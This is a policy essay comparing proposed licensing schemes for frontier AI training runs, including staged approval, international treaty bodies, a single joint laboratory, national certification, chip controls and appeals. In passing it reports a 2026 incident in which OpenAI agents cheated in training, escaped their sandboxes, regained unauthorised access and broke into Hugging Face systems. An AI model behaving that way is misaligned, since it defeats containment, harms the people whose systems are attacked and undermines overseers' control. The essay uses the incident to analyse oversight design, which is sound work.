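*Certified Safe* proposes a system modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation for any training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. It would submit its safety and security plans, along with forecasts of the model's abilities at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Each forecast would include a range, and the developer would test every checkpoint against it. If a result fell outside the range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts,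 and the regulator could then demand tighter security or, in extreme cases, pause the run.

The developer has a reason to forecast honestly, because a forecast that is too high makes it pay for protections it does not need and one that is too low risks a pause. While the model trains, the developer and the regulator agree on what the finished version must demonstrate, so less of the review is left until the end. The regulator would decide on deployment after the final tests and could attach conditions.

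Suppose a developer plans a model with 5×10^11 active parameters and 5×10^13 tokens of training data. Pre-training needs about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which takes 87 days on 50,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 FLOP/s. The authority inspects the data centre and the test environment and lets the run begin. The developer has forecast that, a third of the way through training, the model will solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking tasks.

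On day 29 it solves 45%. The developer cannot explain why, and now forecasts that the finished model will go well beyond what the security plan allowed for. The authority pauses the run for two weeks while the developer restricts access to the weights and improves its monitoring. If the chips sit idle, the pause costs about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run then resumes, and pre-training ends on day 101.

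The next hold point comes before reinforcement learning, during which the model starts to use tools and act on other computers. The authority requires constant monitoring and an immediate stop if agents leave their sandboxes. After this training, evaluators test the model on an isolated network. The authority then lets the developer use the model internally and offer it to selected security teams, but not publish the weights. In this example, the authority never has to predict the model's abilities itself.

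Each hold point in staged permission needs skilled staff who can decide quickly, because a delay leaves expensive hardware idle. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. Secret internal use would be especially hard to detect because no customers would see it. The proposal allows for requiring approval only before sale at first, then adding approval before training when models become more attractive to thieves.

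### What each timing would have caught in 2026

Requiring a licence before training would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. The research model had shown no alarming behaviour before its training began, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox, so an inspector might well have approved both. But the licensing authority could have made monitoring a condition of the licence, which might have mattered more than the decision to approve the run.

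A hold point between the training in May and June and the hacking tests in July would have had a better chance, because agents had already reached the internet without permission by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. If OpenAI had needed outside consent to go on to the tests, it would have had to account for what its staff had seen. But it could only have reported what its leaders knew, and it discovered the full extent of the cheating in training only when it searched its records after the attack.

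The attack also moved too fast for monthly inspections to help once the tests had resumed. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A licence could make such a rule binding and require the authority's consent before the activity restarts.

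A release licence would have missed this attack, but it might have caught the reported weakness in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which led the US government to restrict the model in June. Testers would have had to try the right technique before release. A licence before training could not have caught the weakness, because the finished safeguards did not exist yet.

These decisions soon become outdated if the developer keeps training the model after approval. OpenAI reported that agents from another internal model regained administrator access to its software service on 19 July. This model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next flagship, but OpenAI stressed that it had different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". If so, approval of a shared base model would be poor evidence of how either version behaves.

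Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment every three months and before any large update, but they left "large" undefined. Compute alone is a poor measure of an update's importance. If the developer in the example above adds 3×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning each month, no single update exceeds 2% of the original run, yet the total after a year is 24%. A limit on the size of each update would not catch this. A limit on the total would, but it could still miss a small update that teaches a dangerous skill. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of a model, state which changes the developer may make without asking, and require new tests after any others. This would not be enough for open-weight models, because outsiders can continue the training on their own computers, so the authority would have to consider their likely modifications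 before it let the developer publish the weights.

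## An international body that approves training runs itself

A national regulator could run all the hold points described so far. Some proposals would instead give the decision to an international body, so that a company in California or Hangzhou could not begin a large training run until foreign officials had agreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest legal text for such a body, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, and published the draft in November 2025.

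The draft aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so it combines licensing with a ban. Article IV forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, so the body would mostly be approving models well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues rejected licensing for more advanced models because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align them with human values. Less pessimistic governments could use the same procedure with a higher limit.

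### The approval procedure in Article IV

A government applies for approval, even when a company will do the training. Before the run starts, the government reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the body can ask for further documents. Its staff examine the code and data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system. A log records who looked at what, and safeguards prevent copying. If the government does not give enough access, the body may refuse the run for that reason alone.

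Inspectors representing the United States and China must also be present at the facility. Both have to approve the run in writing before training begins, and either can withhold approval or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. This is the only test Article IV sets for them, but it does not require them to approve a run that passes. They have no deadline and need not give reasons. They may not remove data or storage devices.

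Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the technical body agrees in advance to a set of small modifications. The developer can make these without a new application but must report them. Article IV does not define "small", so the developer and the technical body would have to negotiate the list for each run.

The body can demand checkpoints during training and the finished model at the end. Under Article XIII, its own officials test the models at its facilities or in monitored data centres. This would avoid one weakness of the OpenAI tests in July 2026, when the developer alone decided how to contain its agents. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Article IV has no separate approval step for release.

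The technical body can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised run above the ceiling or create a presumption that the body will approve certain smaller runs.

### Governance and appeals

An Executive Council controls the technical body, and at first its only members are the United States and China. They fund the regular budget and appoint the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall that person early. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. Other countries that join the agreement may be invited to take part in some debates but have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when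 fewer countries have to consent. They leave open which countries might join the Council later.

Under these rules a run is hard to start, because both inspectors must consent, and it may also be hard to stop. The technical body orders any pause, and read literally, the rules could let the United States veto a pause on an American run. China could then raise a dispute. As a last resort it could invoke Article XII, which permits sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware to prevent superintelligence, normally after measures such as sanctions have failed.

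A company that is refused permission cannot itself appeal. Its government can raise a concern with the country responsible, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that fails, the matter goes to the Executive Council, where the country that blocked the run can also block a remedy. This procedure is modelled partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice, but the draft does not mention any court.

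### The version on the book's website

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same compute thresholds and much of the same wording, but its institutions are very different. Its writers say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

| | November 2025 draft | Website version |
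|---|---|---|
| Administering body | Coalition Technical Body | International Superintelligence Agency |
| Governing council | United States and China, by consensus | 15 countries, mostly by majority vote |
| Role of other members | Invited to some debates | One vote each in a conference that elects ten of the Council's members |
| Who approves a run | US and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | The agency; 30 days without a response counts as approval |
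| Limits on technique | Only methods on a whitelist | No whitelist |
| Who learns of a declared run | The United States and China | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation |
| Exceptions | Technical body, subject to either country's veto | Two-thirds of the Council |
| Amendments | Consensus of the Council | Any member country can block |

In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, the agency can extend the 30-day period as often as it likes by giving notice, so the rule favours applicants less than it seems to. Governments may appeal to the Director or the Council against excessive delay. There is no special appeal against an outright refusal, although a government could use the general dispute procedure.

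The larger difference is the veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat and one ordinary vote on the website version's Council, so eight of the 15 members could outvote the United States and China together. This protects an applicant from a single hostile power, but it also makes the treaty less attractive to the two countries whose participation matters most. The November draft gives everyone else less protection in order to win those two over.

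### A single joint laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went further and proposed a consortium that would run the only laboratory in the world allowed to train advanced models above a compute limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Member governments would ban everyone else from training models above the limit and order cloud companies to block such runs. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue elsewhere.

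Outside developers would therefore have no licence to apply for. The consortium would refuse every large run except its own, and the proposal includes no appeal. Scientists could apply to work at the consortium, which would check their expertise, conflicts of interest and security risk, and give some attention to international balance. One variant is closer to licensing because it would let outside researchers use the consortium's computers remotely while the consortium monitored their work.

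The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, and would build stronger models only after proving the earlier ones safe. It would work on isolated networks and share the benefits, such as new medicines, among member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that a single laboratory might slow safety research, because several groups trying different approaches would probably learn faster. They suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also saw a conflict between including many countries and keeping secrets. They did not examine whether governments would accept the ban.

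A monopoly stops companies from putting pressure on a regulator, but it leaves the laboratory judging its own work. The paper mentions a monitoring agency and outside auditing without describing what either could forbid. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes similar trade-offs. Compared with regulated private companies, an international project could reduce racing and improve security, but it could also concentrate power and reduce innovation. The author still tentatively favours one, despite worries about bureaucracy and such an unusual form of government.

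### Aguirre's and Miotti's licences

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would leave more of the work to national authorities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for countries to make developers report the compute used in large models, to cap training and operation, and to impose stricter liability and safety standards on riskier systems. His most distinctive idea is an expiring licence, which the Keep the Future Human website says would be built into chips that perform only a set amount of training or inference (running a trained model) before they need new permission from a "governor".

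If each permission lasted ten days, an 87-day training run would need nine. The governor could end the run by declining to issue the next one, without sending anyone to the data centre. Under Aguirre's system, a run stops if the authority fails to respond, whereas under the website treaty it goes ahead. A developer in a country with independent courts could presumably challenge a refusal there, but its chips would sit idle during a case that could last months. The system also depends on metering on the chip, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among several mechanisms that international proposals rely on but that are not yet reliable enough for governments to use.

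Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the consortium proposal and the founder of ControlAI, has worked on several related schemes. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a multinational institution to enforce a global cap on compute. Companies training models below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", so an authority could refuse a run because the evidence was weak, without having to show that the model was dangerous. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), provides for a hotline, protection for whistleblowers and a review conference at least once a year. The conference could discuss the rules, but it would be too slow to hear appeals from companies waiting to start training.

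A later plan, *A Narrow Path*, is more centralised. Aguirre describes it as sending all frontier development through one international entity, with categorical bans where he would use graduated limits. Even so, the two plans, Aguirre's and Miotti's, both include approval before training, licences for developers or users, and kill switches that can shut down hardware, according to a comparison of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

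A reader's comment on the post announcing *A Narrow Path* argued that a company that has to shut down its own model in an emergency may hesitate because the shutdown is expensive. The reader suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch, so that it could act at once, and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

### Three test cases

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a general-purpose language model with 3×10^23 FLOP. The Chinese inspector approves, but the American inspector decides that one of the training methods is not on the whitelist. Under the November draft, the run cannot start. China can take the matter to the Executive Council or ask the technical body to add the method to the whitelist, but the United States can block both.

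Disagreement therefore counts as refusal. This rule makes sense if approving a dangerous run would be much worse than refusing a harmless one, as the authors believe, but it also allows an inspector to block a run for commercial reasons. If the American inspector did this to Chinese companies, China could hold up American applications in return. The threat might make both sides behave reasonably, or approvals might stop altogether. A French company would be in a weaker position, since it would need both inspectors to agree and France would have no approvals to withhold. Under the website version, France could seek a majority on the Council.

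Suppose the US armed forces want to train a model of the same size on classified satellite images. Article IV has no military exemption, so the technical body would have to see all the code and data, and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run on site. The rules against copying would help, and the commentary lists classified data among the things they should protect. But the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the US and Chinese governments.

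Scher and colleagues expected armed forces to object to monitoring. Article VII lets inspectors monitor chips at sensitive sites with less physical access and more automated checks, but both countries must still approve training in advance. The United States could ask for an exception, which China could veto. If the United States trained a model secretly, it would take a large risk, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run that breaks the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which could be grounds for attack. The website version would keep the details of a lawful run within the agency, but the agency's staff would still see the data. Both versions would probably need a separate military procedure before either country signed.

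Finally, suppose criminals have started using an AI model to break into hospital computers. A company wants to retrain an existing model to find and repair the flaws they exploit, using 5×10^22 FLOP. On 1,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 FLOP/s, the training takes about 35 hours. The two inspectors could approve it the same day, since the November draft has no minimum waiting period. They could also hesitate for weeks, because attackers could use the retrained model too.

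The Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately when inaction would pose a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. The text does not limit this power to tightening the rules, but raising the level at which approval begins would let every other developer train up to the new level too. The emergency power does not cover the whitelist, so it would not help if the repair work depended on a new technique. Of the other designs, Aguirre's metered licence suits this case best, because the governor could allow a few hours of training, look at the results and then decide whether to allow more. The joint laboratory would have to build the tool itself, and its founders wanted it to put safety ahead of speed.

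### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the US lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak secrets, and some controls could help authoritarian governments. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher warned that past treaties are only partial precedents and do not make the proposal normal. When Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

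They consider the drawbacks justified because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. That figure is based on opinion, and in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller might still want inspections, but would find it much harder to justify stopping frontier training for decades.

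The agreement would require governments to register chips, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which a repressive government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive and its owners can control it. Otherwise, the agreement would increase state surveillance without preventing that concentration of power.

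An approval body can also rule only on the runs it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could prevent violations inside monitored data centres, if necessary by cutting the power. But as dangerous models need less compute, developers could train them in smaller facilities that governments cannot find. Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research that makes training more efficient, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.2×10^22 in four years, close to the threshold below which runs need no approval. The approval procedure would therefore not stay effective for long without the research controls, which are the most intrusive part of the agreement.

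Approving new training runs also would not deal with dangerous models that already exist. The draft lets people keep using them because, in August 2025, its authors did not think running them would do much to speed the creation of superintelligence. They acknowledged that if a model could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive. The attack on Hugging Face came during a test, after much of the agents' training was complete, so a body designed in response to it would probably also require permission to run the most dangerous models.

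## National licences under international rules

In several proposals, a national regulator grants or refuses each licence, while an international body sets the standard and checks whether the country meets it. This is a compromise for governments that would never let foreign officials approve their companies' training runs but might let them check how well the national regulator works. The developer deals mainly with its own government, which already has legal power over it and its own reasons to protect the company's secrets.

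### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement in detail and calls it jurisdictional certification. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

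The IAIO would first draw up a minimum standard with national regulators and companies. In one version, every country would have to license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model above a compute threshold, a developer would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to its regulator, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP dates from 2023 and is now well below the frontier.

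The IAIO would then audit the country to check whether it has adopted the standard in law and whether its regulator can enforce it. A country could pass a good law and ignore it, so Trager and colleagues suggest also looking at results. They take this idea from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and assesses each country against 11 practical outcomes. An IAIO auditor could, for example, pick ten past licences and ask what evidence the regulator had for each.

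A country that passes the audit receives a certificate, and one that fails can get help. After the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. A country too small to run an expert regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own government would still impose any penalties.

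Finally, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Similarly, the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country does not meet ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues would consider making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Each country would then have to enforce them to keep its own market access, so nobody would need to organise new sanctions for each violation. They warn that if an important market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

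One study found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, although governments may attach trade penalties mostly to rules they already expect to follow. An import ban would also be hard to apply to AI. A customs officer inspecting a washing machine cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write its software. The ban would probably work best against companies that sell the models themselves.

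Trager and colleagues prefer to audit countries because inspecting the leading companies directly would probably spread their secrets. Auditing countries doesn't fully solve this problem, since a good standard may depend on knowing about a new training technique that one country wants to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could restrict such information to a few staff, or consider a country's recommended standard without hearing the technical reasons for it. Rival governments might find it hard to accept an American standard without knowing those reasons.

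The proposal also assumes that the leading countries already license frontier AI or do something close to it. The United States has no licensing law and the EU relies mainly on notification, so an IAIO would have little to certify. There is more demand for the common standard. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting at the UN General Assembly in September, and the International Chamber of Commerce warned that differing national standards were already raising costs for businesses. AI auditors also want a globally recognised benchmark, but none exists yet.

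### Belfield's chip agreement and the conditional treaty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes tying national licences to the supply of advanced chips. National regulators would start by requiring notice of large training runs, then ask for a safety case, and might eventually require approval for each run. They could also decide whether to authorise the release of a potentially high-risk model. If independent tests did not show it was safe enough, they could demand more safeguards or further training.

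An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It could grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Within its own borders, each government could likewise refuse a company a large concentration of chips until the company accepted oversight.

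Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas between six and 59 companies make each of the controlled dual-use nuclear goods. Withholding chips also works earlier than an import ban, because it can prevent a large training run from starting. Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

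The agreement has less to offer a country that expects to make its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it built up its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but he is not a neutral judge because he serves in the government that imposes the limits.

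US policy also differs from Belfield's plan in what a country must do to get the chips. The United States restricts sales to China partly to keep its lead, so China could not obtain better chips just by passing a safety audit. The plan could influence China only if the United States were willing to sell to a certified rival. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, which makes their version easier for the United States to accept and less attractive to China.

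In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that relies more directly on the safety institutes. It would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management. An international network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

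This would give power to people who already know how to test models, so governments would not have to build a large new inspectorate. But stopping companies requires different legal powers from advising them. Each country would have to give its institute those powers or promise to carry out the network's decisions. Belfield's 2024 list of the network's members includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. If China stayed out, a pause would restrain only the member countries.

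### European bank and medicine licences

The European Union already divides bank licensing between national and central authorities. A company that wants to open a bank in a euro-area country applies to the national supervisor there. If the company does not meet the conditions in national law, the supervisor rejects the application. Otherwise it sends a draft approval to the European Central Bank (ECB), which normally has ten working days to object and can extend that period once. If the ECB does not object, the approval takes effect. The ECB can later withdraw the licence, after consulting the national supervisor.

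Opening a bank in the euro area requires approval from both the national regulator and the ECB, which reviews a file the national regulator has prepared. The ECB has a short deadline, so it cannot block an application by ignoring it. A licensing system for AI could similarly give most of the work to the regulator that knows the developer and have a central body catch lenient decisions.

For many new medicines, the manufacturer applies centrally, to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Member countries nominate most of the experts on the EMA's committee, and their national agencies supply the assessment teams. The committee has up to 210 days to give its opinion, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. The European Commission then makes a binding decision. Once the Commission authorises the medicine, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. If patients are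 in urgent danger, a member country can suspend the medicine's use on its own territory while the EU decides what to do.

This arrangement saves scarce experts' time, since 27 countries do not each have to assess the same drug. It would suit the release of a model better than the start of a training run, because the EMA judges a finished product with trial results. Both European systems also depend on shared laws and on a court whose rulings member countries accept, and that court would be much harder to reproduce worldwide than the division of work.

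### Which country grants the licence

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and sells access to it in Australia. Each country controls something the others do not:

| Country | What it can control directly | Decision that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | The building, the chips and the power supply | Whether the data centre is secure enough for the run |
| Canada | The company's managers, records and finances | Whether the developer's safety plans and test results are good enough |
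| Australia | Sales to local customers | Whether the company may offer the model there |

The proposal by Trager and colleagues fits this case fairly well. The UAE would license the data centre, and Canada would license the firm. Australia would admit the product only if it came from certified countries. It is less clear who would license the model itself, because both the UAE and Canada could claim that authority. If both do, the developer needs two approvals, and if each leaves it to the other, nobody examines the whole project.

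The rules could name one country as the lead regulator. Canada, the developer's home country, is the better choice in this example because it can question the managers and punish them if they lied. A host country might also see only part of the run, since the company could split it between data centres in several countries. Even so, the UAE should be able to refuse to host the run if the site is not secure. The rules could let the original regulator keep the case until it has decided, to discourage the company from moving its headquarters to escape a refusal.

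A lead regulator has great power over users in other countries. After the US directive of June, Anthropic's two models "went dark worldwide", as Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A foreign hospital that depended on one of them would have had no say in the decision. An international standard could require the lead regulator to warn other countries and, where the danger allows, give users time to switch.

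### Australia's plan

Australia mostly uses frontier models built by foreign companies. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans to legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to keep models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and adapt when the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

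Under the announced duties, a developer would have to allow an evaluation but would not have to pass it or wait for consent before launch, so the plan is not yet a licensing scheme. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company.

The duties would apply to development as well as sales, so Australia would be setting conditions for work in American laboratories. It has some influence because companies want its customers, but a large developer could decide that the market was too small to justify complying. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr to increase the pressure. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, would make access to their combined markets depend on testing before deployment and independent audits. This would implement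 the import side of certification without waiting for the United States or China.

Controlling sales would not protect Australia from every danger. On the day of the announcement, the government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. An agent can reach such a site from a data centre anywhere, even if its developer has no Australian customers. The review's 18 recommendations included considering compulsory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time, but a foreign developer with no business in Australia would have little reason to obey such a rule. To control those developers, Australia needs a regulator in their home country, or an international body that can put pressure on that regulator.

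### When regulators disagree

Countries can reach different decisions about a model that runs on the developer's own servers and still each apply their own law. Authorities in Brazil, the EU and California made demands of Elon Musk's company xAI after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised deepfakes. According to Just Security, xAI blocked the deepfakes only where they were illegal.

Separate national decisions do not work for an open-weight model. Once the developer publishes the weights in one country, people in every other country can download them, so a single approval makes all the refusals ineffective. Regulators need to decide jointly before publication, and they need a rule for what happens if they disagree.

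Suppose ten regulators judge a model independently and each is wrong 5% of the time. If a single refusal blocks publication, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses a safe model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a single approval is enough, a dangerous model has the same chance of being approved somewhere. Real regulators would share evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figures would probably be lower. A vote in one committee, as at the EMA, avoids both extremes, but governments on the losing side have to accept the result.

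National decisions can also contradict each other. In June, the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Australians could not have tested either model. If Australia's evaluation duty had been in force then, the developer would have had to withdraw from Australia, break one of the two laws, or persuade Australia to accept an American evaluator. Regulators could settle this in advance by agreeing on evaluators whom both governments trust.

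Recognising another country's decision saves work but makes other countries dependent on that country's regulator. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day. The United States, whose regulator had certified it, followed on 13 March. European officials carried out their own review before letting the aircraft return. An AI agreement would similarly need to let a country restrict a model immediately, without waiting for the lead regulator, when it finds new evidence of danger. The agreement could then require that country to give the lead regulator the evidence within a few days or lift the restriction.

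### Moving to the most lenient country

A developer that dislikes a strict regulator may move to a country with a more lenient one. Shipping has this problem because shipowners can register vessels in countries they have little connection with, such as Panama or Liberia, so ports inspect foreign ships themselves. Certified countries could similarly test models from places whose regulators they do not trust. In aviation, the United States does its own checks of other countries' regulators.

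Trade measures reduce the benefit of moving to an uncertified country. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, 60% of it from certified countries. Moving would risk $18 billion a year, which is not worth it to avoid a two-week pause that costs $34 million. A government laboratory, or a company that uses its models internally and sells nothing, has no sales to lose, but controls on chips might still restrain it.

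Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could start with a small group of countries. A small group can agree sooner and does not need its rivals' consent, but if it stays small, developers have more countries outside it to move to. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticises Amodei's idea of democracies sharing chips and coordinating regulation because the risks do not stop at the group's borders. For the largest training runs, a group without China would also leave out the second-largest centre of frontier development.

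Neither the United States nor China would easily give in to trade pressure, so each needs its own reason to keep its regulator strict. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that such a reason exists. In Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they make the case that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. A simple example makes clear what this claim depends on. Suppose the US government values the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers being better:

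| | China restrains its developers | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains its developers | 10 | 0 |
| The United States races | 8 | 4 |

If p is the chance that China keeps to the rules, restraint is worth 10p to Washington and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. An audit could give Washington enough confidence that China was complying, and Beijing would need the same confidence about the United States. But if Washington values winning the race alone at 12 rather than 8, racing is better whatever China does. The agreement would then need both audits and penalties that make cheating less attractive. Whether restraint is rational therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks winning would be.

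In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that countries can constrain development in ways that they can verify, report and audit. If so, national licences could give each side evidence about the other, provided that outsiders can check it. Outsiders can check the size of a training run and the security of a data centre more easily than whether a regulator was right to accept a safety case. A lenient country could exploit this by accepting weak safety cases and keeping complete records of its decisions.

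### Who hears appeals

When a national regulator refuses a licence, the developer would normally appeal to that country's courts. This is one of the main advantages of national licensing over approval by an international body, because the courts already exist and can order the regulator to reconsider. The position is less clear when the regulator refused only because an international standard required it, since a national judge could overturn the refusal and put the country's certificate at risk.

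The EU dealt with a similar problem in banking. In a 2018 case about Silvio Berlusconi's stake in a bank, the Court of Justice ruled that only EU courts can review the steps national authorities take to prepare an ECB decision. Without that rule, a national court and an EU court could reach opposite conclusions about the same decision. Applicants can also ask an internal ECB panel for a review before they go to court. This review is quicker than a lawsuit, but the panel's opinion does not bind the ECB.

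Appeals on technical questions can go back to experts. In July 2024 the EMA's committee recommended against authorising lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee supported the drug for a narrower group of patients whose genes put them at lower risk. The Commission approved it the following April. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a public release and, on appeal, let the developer offer the model to a few security teams.

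The US restrictions of June 2026 followed no such procedure. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out that the government lifted its limits on Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks through informal negotiations. The negotiations were faster than most lawsuits, but they produced no reasoned decision that another company could rely on or a foreign regulator could examine. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

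A country that loses its certificate would also need somewhere to appeal. It could challenge the resulting import bans at the World Trade Organization, but its appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. An appeals panel set up under the agreement itself would be better, with members from neither the accused country nor its main rivals.

Any of these appeals would have to move quickly, because leaving 50,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost a developer $72 million at $2 per chip-hour. Letting the run continue during the appeal would avoid this cost but could defeat the purpose of the refusal. If the run has already started, the regulator could let the developer save a checkpoint and use the chips for other work during the appeal.

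## What should trigger the duty to apply: compute, capability or company size

A licensing body cannot examine every training run, so the law has to say which developers must apply. The trigger could be a threshold for training compute, model capability or company size. It decides only who has to apply. A trigger that is too broad subjects harmless projects to paperwork and delay, while one that is too narrow can let a dangerous project go ahead without any authority examining it.

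For permission before training, a good trigger is known before the run starts, can be checked by outsiders, tracks danger and is hard to game. Each of the three candidates fails at least one of these tests:

| | Compute | Capability | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | Yes, within a margin of error | No, only as a forecast | Yes, from accounts and budgets |
| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, with access to chip records | Yes, with access to the finished model | Yes, by auditing the company |
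| Does it track danger? | Loosely | Most directly | Indirectly |
| How could a developer game it? | By choosing methods or counting rules that give a low total | By not looking for dangerous abilities | By dividing the company |

### Why the law counts compute

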